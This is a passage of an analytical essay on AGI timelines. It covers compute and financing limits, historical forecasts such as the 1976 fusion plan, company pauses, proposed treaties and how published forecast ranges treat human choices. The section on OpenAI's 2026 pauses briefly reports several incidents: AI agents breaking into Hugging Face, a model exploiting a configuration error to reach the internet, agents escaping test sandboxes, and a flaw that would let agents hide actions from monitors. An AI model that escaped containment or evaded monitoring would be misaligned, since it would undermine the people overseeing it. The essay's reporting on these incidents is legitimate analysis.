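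If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2030, a forecaster with these beliefs would also have to sharply raise their median estimate of the remaining wait, to 23 years, even though nothing surprising had happened. Anyone who holds Todd's view should therefore expect the public debate over timelines to look very different in the early 2030s, whether or not AGI has arrived.

The argument depends on growth slowing at about the right time. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, current trends appear set to continue through 2030, which gives little reason to expect a much earlier end. A much later end is hard to imagine, because spending would soon reach sums that only a company whose AI was already transforming the economy could pay. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up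 from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing 4x a year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry's capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion.

### What could end the growth sooner

Money, the most obvious limit, does not seem to be the tightest one at present. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It also noted that the largest AI companies plan projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits and possibly more than they can raise on their own.

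Large technology companies have paid for much of the construction so far, but they are running out of spare income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they must use savings, borrow or sell shares, so the pace depends more on whether lenders and shareholders expect AI to pay off. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on computing had reduced demand for its shares. That is a sign of doubt about one company, but the same article described an industry that was spending nearly $700 billion a year and still could not buy enough computing to meet demand.

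The supply of chips is a firmer constraint. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they could grow faster than the total for a short time by taking a larger share. If their computing power grew 5x a year while the world's grew 2.5x, their share would double every year, and a share of 25% would reach 100% in two years. They could gain a little more time by devoting more of their chips to a single training run, leaving fewer for experiments and paying customers. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, as in the second row of the table.

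AI companies use the same chips to serve customers and to run experiments. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the computing capacity to produce it. This demand gives AI companies more revenue to buy chips later, but makes large experiments more expensive now.

Power and construction both limit and delay the growth of computing power. AI worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. The largest data centers are approaching a gigawatt, enough electricity for about a million American homes, and one of that size takes about two years to build. This delay makes the near future easier to forecast, because much of the capacity that will open by 2028 is already under construction. If investors lost confidence today, the full effect on computing power would not appear for about two years.

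A war could act much faster. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade or invasion of Taiwan could stop most new supplies while leaving existing chips running. If training compute in the illustration stopped growing after two years but algorithms kept improving 3x a year, the waits would be 5.5 and 13.8 years. The waits would be longer still in Whitfill and colleagues' model, because algorithms would improve more and more slowly without more computing power for experiments. 80,000 Hours says a global recession or another pandemic could also bring the bottlenecks forward. Governments and companies could also slow the growth on purpose.

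Investment also depends on research results, which widens the range further. If AI improves quickly, customers pay more for it and investors provide more money, which speeds up the next round of research. If results disappoint, investors may withdraw just as researchers need more money. Forecasters who treat funding and technical progress as independent will therefore give too little probability to both very early and very late dates.

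### A date for every budget

Nuclear fusion provides an example of a forecast whose planners stated how much money it assumed. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the federal agency in charge of fusion research, estimated in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (July 1976) when the United States could have a demonstration fusion power plant. ERDA described five levels of effort, which it called "Logics", and estimated a date for each level that could be expected to produce a plant.

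| Level of effort | Demonstration plant starts | Total cost from 1978 | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

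(The costs are in 1978 dollars, and the yearly averages are simple divisions of the totals.)

Up to the fourth level, a faster program would have cost less in total because it would have had fewer years of running costs. The fifth level would have cost $5.4 billion more than the fourth but saved only three years. Some steps, such as building an experimental reactor and learning from it before designing the next, take time however much money is available.

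ERDA also separated the uncertainty about money from the uncertainty about science. With funding at the third level, the plant would open in 1998 if the leading design, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber called a tokamak, worked well enough. If researchers had to switch to another design, it would open in about 2004 or 2007. The budget could move the opening date by 15 years, from 1990 to 2005, while the design could move it by up to nine. The planners did not control the budget, since the need for fusion, the nation's intentions and the funding "are finally decided by others".

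None of the dates came true, and half a century later no demonstration fusion plant is supplying electricity. The country never sustained spending at the faster levels. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) described the goal of a working reactor by 2000 as a product of the energy crisis and said that changes in energy supplies and the economy had altered its priorities.

A lack of money does not fully explain the failure. In 1979 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that fusion was still in basic research. "Formidable" problems in physics and engineering remained, and the auditors thought it premature to assume that scientists had even identified all of them. Full funding might have revealed those problems sooner without solving them by 1990. Nobody tried full funding, so the faster dates were never tested.

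The plan was a set of conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated condition is met. Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach for AGI because an estimate of how the date changes with investment is more useful to policymakers than a single probability. But the fusion dates for each budget were only as good as the planners' understanding of the remaining problems, and AI researchers understand the requirements for AGI less well than ERDA understood those for a reactor.

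### Goertzel's ten years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel attached a much vaguer condition to his forecast. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". Three years later, he said at the Singularity Summit that only seven years were left, according to The New Atlantis (2009). The magazine's reporter added that the original ten years had come with the caveat "if we really tried".

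No singularity had arrived by the end of 2016. Goertzel could reply that the world had not really tried, and by today's standards it hadn't, since Anthropic alone now spends more on computing every few weeks than most AI projects of that period could have hoped to spend in a decade. But in 2009 he was counting down the years as though the effort had already begun. He also never said how much money or how many researchers would count as trying, so no outcome could have disproved his claim. ERDA, by contrast, tied its dates to yearly budgets that anyone could check.

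By March 2024, Goertzel thought super-intelligent AI could arrive by 2029 and the singularity would follow soon after, according to *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* (Felton, 2024). His date had moved at least 13 years later in the 18 years since his first talk. The new forecast may still prove right, and investors are now making something much closer to the determined effort he asked for. But its success would be little help in judging his original claim, because a project that succeeds in 2029 with hundreds of billions of dollars a year is no evidence that a smaller one could have succeeded by 2016.

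## How far could laws, treaties and company pauses move the date?

Goertzel's ten-year forecast assumed that the world would try hard to build AI. A forecast can also fail if people decide to hold the work back, and in 2026 that became a real possibility. OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, the heads of rival companies called for slower progress, and the American and Chinese governments began talks about superintelligence.

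How long restraint could delay the singularity depends on who takes part. A pause by one company would probably delay it by only weeks or months, because the rest of the industry would carry on. If the leading companies slowed down together, they might delay it by a year or two. An international limit that governments enforced could hold for decades, so it is the only one of these measures that could by itself explain why forecasts differ by decades.

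### Why a year's pause can cost less than a year

A pause delays AGI only by the progress it prevents:

delay = length of the pause × share of normal progress that stops

The earlier illustration uses invented figures in which training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute then accounts for 59% of each year's progress and algorithms for 41%. The effect of a one-year pause would therefore depend heavily on what it covers.

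| What stops for a year | What continues | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Nothing | 12 months |
| Growth in computing power | Work on algorithms | 7 months |
| Work on algorithms | Growth in computing power | 5 months |
| Large training runs only | Chip purchases and work on algorithms | Little or none |

The bottom row is the closest to what most people mean by a pause. A company that trains no large models for a year, but keeps installing chips and improving its algorithms, can afterwards train the model it would have had anyway. People who worry about badly designed pauses call this stored-up progress an *overhang*. The company would probably not catch up completely, because researchers learn things from large models that they cannot learn from small ones, and the postponed training run takes time. If the pause also stopped experiments, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies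 that algorithms would improve more slowly, bringing the delay closer to a full year. The delay could exceed a year if the pause frightened investors into spending less.

### When one company stops

A company that pauses alone can delay the world's first AGI by no more than its lead over the next company. In an invented example, the leader is 24 months from AGI and its closest rival is 27 months away. If the leader pauses for a year, the rival gets there first, in 27 months, so the pause delays the first AGI by only three months. If only the rival pauses, the date doesn't change.

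OpenAI's pauses were much shorter than that. During a test in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents built on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead.

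In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The two pauses add up to 25 days, a little over a quarter of the 89 days that METR's time horizon has recently taken to double. Some work continued during at least the first pause, so together they probably moved the date by less than 25 days, not counting any delay from the long hold on the largest run.

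The new safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the model runs it monitors. Even if that 20% applied to all of OpenAI's computing, a company whose computing power grows fivefold a year would make up for it in about six weeks. A fixed percentage overhead therefore causes only a one-time delay, unless the percentage keeps rising.

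Both times, OpenAI stopped because of an incident and restarted after fixing the problems it had found. More such incidents are likely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws. In October METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, described several more flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the flaws affecting its released products, but they had not verified the repairs. Pauses for repairs might become routine, but each would last only until the repair was done.

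In November, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated how much time this could gain. He assumed six more generations of models before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and no progress at all during the waiting periods. That gives 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he considered absurdly little. He also thought six generations might be far too many.

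The true gain would be smaller than 84 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, each waiting period of W days costs

W × (1 − 1/r)

If r is 1.5, an invented figure, a 14-day wait delays progress by less than five days, and six generations of models add up to a 28-day delay. If r is 10, the six-generation delay is 76 days. The rule would therefore mostly delay the fastest scenarios. It has little effect while each model is a modest improvement on the last, but delays progress by nearly the full 14 days per model if AI starts to improve itself very quickly.

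In 2023 Anthropic pledged to halt work that might be dangerous, but in early 2026 it loosened the pledge, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The new rule makes sense for a company considering only its direct effect on the date, since pausing without a lead would not delay it. But if every company adopted the rule, none would pause when the race was closest.

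Supporters of stopping alone hope to have an indirect effect by raising awareness. In late 2026 Scott Alexander criticized this approach, which he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He argues that if the companies that take the dangers seriously have stopped, less careful ones will be building superintelligence. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue, and that people who resign and raise the alarm do have an effect.

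Some evidence supports that last claim. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that worries about safety went mainstream after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Within days, Anthropic's own chief executive called for a slowdown. Nobody can show that the resignation caused this call, since the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the same people. Still, an employee's departure does almost nothing to slow progress directly, so any effect on the date must come through other people's decisions.

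### When rivals slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed even about the tools. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach seemed better than panic in a crisis.

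Amodei, who had also signed, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to check, while training continues. He hoped slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In 2023, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

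Delaying critical capabilities by a year or two would require a much larger slowdown than any the companies have promised. The sooner those capabilities are due, the more companies would have to slow down to gain the same amount of time. If the capabilities are a year away at the present pace, companies would have to work at half speed to gain one year and at a third of their present speed to gain two. If the capabilities are four years away, working at 80% of the present speed would gain a year.

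Amodei made the plan more specific in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period like Anthropic's, but it would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. On Häggström's generous assumptions, waiting periods for six generations of models would gain 12 to 18 months, which reaches the lower part of Amodei's target. If researchers kept working with the older model and r were 1.5, the gain would fall to between four and six months.

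Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to follow it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the idea to his own proposal for an industry standards body. That body would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, according to Business Standard's *From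 AI race to AI brakes*. Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not say how slow the pace should be. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without the government's help.

The government has offered help with inspection but not with slowing down. In late September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Evaluators can tell whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't require it to make one. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Trump, whom Alberto quotes as saying "whoever wins AI wins", has rejected a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China.

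Even with Trump's support, a slowdown limited to American companies would have the same weakness as a pause at one company, because a rival, in this case China, would carry on. To keep Beijing from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and protect American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. How long American companies could slow down without losing their lead then depends on how far behind China is. Alberto thinks it is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten that lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also sees an American advantage, but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

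### When governments enforce a limit

Only an agreement that included China would remove that constraint. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at their September summit to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue was under way. He said the two sides were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents and expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

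None of this limits AI training. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive rules for AI. Even to set up a warning system, both countries would first have to make their own companies report incidents, and then agree on which incidents count. McGuire thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

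Researchers have nevertheless drafted a treaty that could cause a long delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would check compliance in several ways. The researchers believe it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they admit that the political will does not exist and that better AI, or new ways of developing it, could weaken the agreement.

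The treaty would weaken because inspectors can find giant data centers far more easily than they can detect new ideas. Within a few years, according to an essay in Persuasion that also calls for a ban, building superintelligence might take so little computing power that monitoring becomes impossible.

In an invented example, AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best system, as before, and a secret project can hide a thousandth of the computing power used to train that system. The project must then make up a factor of ten million through better algorithms and chips.

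| What continues despite the treaty | Years until the secret project can succeed |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 3x a year, and chips per dollar 1.49x | 11 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year | 15 |
| Algorithms improve at half that rate, in orders of magnitude | 29 |
| Algorithms improve at a quarter of that rate | 59 |

In this example, a treaty that covered only chips would gain about a decade. To hold for longer, it would also have to slow research, which is why Scher and colleagues include research in their prohibitions. The size of the hidden project matters less. If the project could hide ten times as much computing power, the figures in the three lower rows would each shrink by about a seventh.

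Alexander gives one of the few published estimates of how long an agreement could last. On Astral Codex Ten, he writes that a good pause "could buy 20-50 years". He assumes that the United States and China monitor each other's data centers and limit training to a slow rate, so that researchers can test each generation of AI thoroughly before the next. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because algorithms would eventually let small groups outside both countries' control race ahead. In the example above, a delay of 20 to 50 years would require slowing algorithmic progress to between about 70% and 30% of its present rate. Alexander did not derive his range this way, and he says some of the ideas came from unpublished drafts.

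He does not think such an agreement is likely. He gives a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause if the US government wanted one today and approached China. He raises this to 40% for an agreement at any time before AI reaches the point where humans could no longer stop it from eliminating them. The higher figure allows for a change of government in Washington and for a disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks frightened them about terrorism. His policy forecast therefore depends partly on the chance of such a disaster before the point of no return, which he puts at 50%.

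### Can people choose at all?

Long before 2026, philosophers and social scientists were arguing about whether anyone could stop the technology behind a singularity. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers described two kinds of obstacle that could prevent a singularity even if it is technically possible. *Situational* obstacles are circumstances such as a nuclear war or a lack of resources. *Motivational* obstacles arise when people don't want to build the technology, or when others use law, money or military force to stop those who do. He thought it entirely possible to stop them this way but doubted that it could work forever.

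Forecasters need different evidence for the two kinds of obstacle. Wars and recessions have happened often enough to give a rough idea of how likely they are in any decade. No government has yet banned an AI system on the verge of superintelligence, so forecasters have no past rate for such bans. OpenAI's pauses involved both kinds of obstacle, because an accident happened and the company's managers then decided it was serious enough to stop work.

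Chalmers also described a discussion with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. Most thought the American government would not try to prevent superhuman AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Trump made much the same argument sixteen years later.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe turned that argument into a general theory in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly used the term as a criticism, but Dafoe thought the view was partly right and competition explained why. A society that refuses a technology with large military or economic benefits risks losing power or wealth to those that adopt it. Over time, societies that use the technology spread, and the others copy them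 or decline, even if none of them wanted this outcome.

The events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, citing a political climate that put competitiveness ahead of safety. More than a thousand people who build AI signed a statement that competition kept them from slowing down. According to Homeland Security News Wire, scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

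Dafoe's theory is more about whether a technology arrives than when. He argued that determinism fits best at large scales, while individual choices matter more when we look closely at particular people and places. Competition might make AGI inevitable within a century, but choices could still move its date by thirty years, which is a large difference for anyone trying to predict it.

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers discussed earlier, disputed the assumption that AI progress is inevitable in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed valuable technologies that people had held back. US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Public opposition and regulation slowed nuclear power and genetically modified food. In the 1970s, geneticists voluntarily suspended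 some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California.

Her best example against Dafoe is the genetic modification of humans. It might make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues it, and countries did not need a treaty to hold back. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him. The other examples show that decades-long delays are possible, but most involve much weaker competition than AI does. A company that obeyed the rules on strep A vaccines did not expect a rival to take over its whole industry, and governments did not think they needed the vaccine to avoid losing a war. The benefits of editing human embryos would also take a generation to appear, while an AI company can earn billions from a new model within months.

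Grace's more fundamental objection, which the draft treaty's supporters share, was that competition favors a technology only if it benefits whoever builds it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty calls the race a coordination problem, because no state gains from machines that escape human control but every state fears falling behind.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the danger. The payoffs are invented. Two powers each value winning the race at +10, losing it at −10, racing each other to a draw at −4 and not racing at 0. If either of them builds superintelligence, there is a chance q that everyone loses control of it, which costs each power 100. A power that expects its rival to hold back compares 0 with the value of building alone:

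10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q

This is negative if q is above 1/11, or about 9%. Above that level, a power that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. If it expects the rival to build, it does better by racing, whatever q is, because it faces the same danger either way and would rather draw than lose. So when q is above the threshold, it is stable for both powers to hold back and also stable for both to race. Below it, each power does better by racing whatever the other does, which is the situation the determinist describes.

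People who agree that competition is fierce can therefore disagree about whether it rules out a slowdown. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins makes sense if q is small. If leaders came to believe q was large, they would still need to know what the other side was doing. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who wrote Anthropic's call for a pause option in June, identified this as the hard part: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". They added that whoever secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead.

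### How policy changes the range

A forecaster who thinks competition settles the outcome should add very little time for policy, perhaps a few months for pauses like OpenAI's. If the forecaster instead thinks people can choose the outcome, but can't predict their choice, the forecast should allow for a much later date.

In the table's example, if there is no treaty, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, with a median wait of five years. If governments agree on a treaty, progress stops for 30 years, which is within Alexander's range, and then the old odds return. The 15% and 40% chances also come from Alexander, though he gave them for slightly different events.

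| Chance of a treaty | 10% chance of AGI within | Median wait | 90% chance of AGI within |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 years | 5 years | 17 years |
| 15%, starting now | 0.9 years | 6.4 years | 34 years |
| 40%, starting now | 1.3 years | 13 years | 40 years |
| 40%, starting in four years if AGI has not arrived | 0.8 years | 5.8 years | 40 years |
| 100%, starting now | 31 years | 35 years | 47 years |

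A 15% chance of a treaty is enough to double the late end of the range. If a treaty were certain, every date would move 30 years later, but the 80% interval would still be about 16 years wide. Shorter delays have much less effect. If the companies were certain to gain Amodei's two years, each date in the top row would move by at most two years. If nobody knew whether they would succeed, the interval would widen by at most two years.

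The fourth row is the most realistic, since governments need time to negotiate. In that case there is a 43% chance that AGI arrives before the treaty can take effect, and the median moves by less than a year. The possibility of a treaty still adds more than twenty years to the late end of the forecast range. The effect could be larger for the singularity than for AGI, because many of the agreements Alexander has in mind might come after AGI but before superintelligence.

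## Do published ranges allow for human choices, and can they?

Allowing for a possible treaty can add more than twenty years to the late end of a forecast. Many forecasters deliberately leave that possibility out and estimate how quickly AI would advance if nobody held it back, so the width of their ranges comes from uncertainty about the technology.

### What the forecasters assume

| Forecast | Condition | Human choices it allows for |
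|---|---|---|
| HLMI, survey by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" | Ordinary changes in funding and effort |
| 39 separate tasks, same survey | A leading lab could do the task within a year "if they chose to" | None about whether to build the system once it is feasible |
| Automated coder, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | "going as fast as is technically feasible" | None |
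| Automated research staff, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "no substantial deliberate slowdown" | Small slowdowns and changes in investment |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Any that do not delay AGI beyond 2100 |
| AGI, Metaculus | None | All |

The August forecast is conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible, so it would not apply if investors lost interest in AI. The November forecast still would, because nobody would have slowed the work on purpose.

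The August forecasts are the best test of the claim that wide ranges reflect human choices, because Lifland and colleagues published three of them under the same condition. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, a little over three years. Halstead's ran to January 2050. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, or 43 years. Policy cannot account for any of that width, or for Lifland's interval being thirteen times as long as Kokotajlo's. Kwa had already shown for METR that one technical parameter in the group's model could move the date by 21 years.

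Older models differ even more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review of forecasting models in which median dates ranged from 2052 for Cotra's method to after 3000 for a model based on the number of insights still needed. A model based on copying a human brain in software gave 2064. The latest dates look very doubtful after the progress of the past two years. The models use technical requirements or past rates of discovery, so policy doesn't explain their differences.

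Grace and colleagues' own survey provides another check. Its no-disruption condition applied to the question about HLMI but not to the one about full automation of labor, which got much later dates. Respondents may have been allowing for wars, bans and depressions in the second question, but these could hardly explain the whole gap. If the chance of HLMI rises steadily from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it reaches 30% in 2037, while the chance of full automation by then was only 10%. For disruption alone to cut 30% to 10%, respondents would have to believe that a disruption had at least a two-in-three chance of delaying the research by 2037.

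By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's date assumes only that AGI arrives before 2100, without ruling out any cause of delay. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050. Someone who gave both answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%. The published date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100, which includes a permanent ban as well as a technical dead end, but it does include cases where a treaty delays AGI until 2080.

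Only Metaculus asks for a date with no such condition. Its main question is when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, and the site scores forecasters against what happens, so they have to allow for treaties, recessions and even a company that keeps its system secret. The combined forecast doesn't show how much each of these widens its range. But the average date moved about 45 years closer in five years, and no government imposed or lifted any limit on AI that could explain a change of that size, so forecasters were probably responding mostly to technical news.

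### Multiplying in the chance of derailment

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is Less Than 1% Likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) explicitly estimated the odds of interference. They set a very high standard for transformative AGI, requiring it to do nearly every human task, including physical work, for no more than a human worker costs. They listed ten things that must all go right by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had gone right.

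| What has to go right | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks fast enough | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
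| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1.1% and the last five to 38%, which gives 0.4% overall. Leaving out regulation would raise the result only to 0.6%, and leaving out all five kinds of derailment would raise it to 1.1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made more effort than most forecasters to include human choices, but nearly all of their pessimism comes from technical and industrial obstacles.

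Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the method more than the individual numbers. One reader of *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is Less Than 1% Likely* pointed out that simply multiplying probabilities works only for independent events. Cheap AI and a massive expansion of chip production, for example, are likely to occur together. The authors agreed that such factors were strongly correlated but said they had allowed for the correlation. Their 46% estimate for chips and power assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and it would have been much lower without that assumption.

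This is the correct way to multiply, but it is hard to do in practice. The war estimate relied heavily on a conflict over Taiwan. But by that point in the calculation, the world has already expanded chip production enormously, probably in many countries, so losing Taiwan's factories would do less damage. Regulation has a similar problem, because strict rules would slow work on algorithms and chips, so a world where both have succeeded on time probably doesn't have strict rules. A critic raised both points, and later still disagreed with the war estimate but not necessarily with the regulation estimate. One author conceded that they might have relied too much on where factories are today when estimating the effect of a Taiwan war.

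Another reader objected that the list made success depend on too many separate things. For example, if algorithms turn out much more efficient than the brain, AI does not need computing to be as cheap as the list requires. The reader compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above average. If the numbers are independent and symmetrically distributed, the true chance is 50%, but the faulty method gives 1 in 32. The authors replied that their conditional probabilities avoided this mistake, and that the product was so small because they were uncertain about each step. But it is odd for uncertainty about ten steps to produce 99.6% confidence about the result. Critics call this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy.

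The authors had no good answer to another objection, that they had counted only events that could delay AI. A critic suggested three that could speed it up: an international race, a surge in investment, and an expensive early AGI that makes the missing discoveries. If each has a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule, there is a 14% chance that at least one does, and the overall estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%. One of the authors called including such events "very reasonable". By late 2026, investment had surged and American leaders were describing AI as a race with China. A forecaster who allows for human choices has to include those that could speed AI up as well as those that could delay it.

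### How much of the width comes from policy?

Multiplying probabilities gives the chance of AGI by one date. To see how policy affects a whole range, a forecaster can apply the law of total variance to policies instead of forecasters. If policy i has probability pᵢ, mean wait μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the overall mean wait is μ, then

Var(T) = Σ pᵢσᵢ² + Σ pᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

T is the wait for AGI. The first sum is the average variance within policies, and the second is the variance between the policies' means. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far dates typically fall from their mean. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

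| Policy | Probability | Mean wait, years | Standard deviation, years | Contribution to variance within policies | Contribution to variance between policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhindered progress | 50% | 6 | 5 | 12.5 | 9.0 |
| Slowed progress | 35% | 10 | 6 | 12.6 | 0.02 |
| A long halt | 15% | 25 | 10 | 15.0 | 32.6 |
| All together | 100% | 10.25 | 9.0 | 40.1 | 41.7 |

The total variance is 81.8, which gives a standard deviation of about 9 years. Uncertainty about which policy people will choose accounts for 51% of the variance. If the forecaster learned which policy it would be, the average remaining variance would be 40.1, equivalent to a standard deviation of 6.3 years, so the typical error would fall by only 30%.

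The result depends heavily on the halt, although that is the least likely of the three policies. If its probability falls to 5% and the probability of unhindered progress rises to 60%, the standard deviation drops to 7.1 years and policy's share of the variance drops to 36%. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could therefore publish noticeably different ranges if one thinks a treaty is more likely.

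Technical uncertainty matters just as much. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 years under every policy, as it might be for a forecaster whose range has a tail as long as Lifland's. With the original probabilities and means, policy then accounts for only 9% of the variance, and including policy raises the standard deviation from 20 years to 21.

The opposite is true for someone with a narrow technical range like Kokotajlo's. If the technical standard deviation is a year and a half, even a 5% chance of a 30-year halt accounts for 95% of the variance. The 80% interval would change much less, because it excludes the latest 10% of outcomes, which would include all those with a halt. If the chance of a halt were 15%, some of those outcomes would fall inside the interval and move its late end back by decades. Human choices therefore matter most to the forecasts of people who think AGI is technically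 close, but these forecasts often omit those choices.

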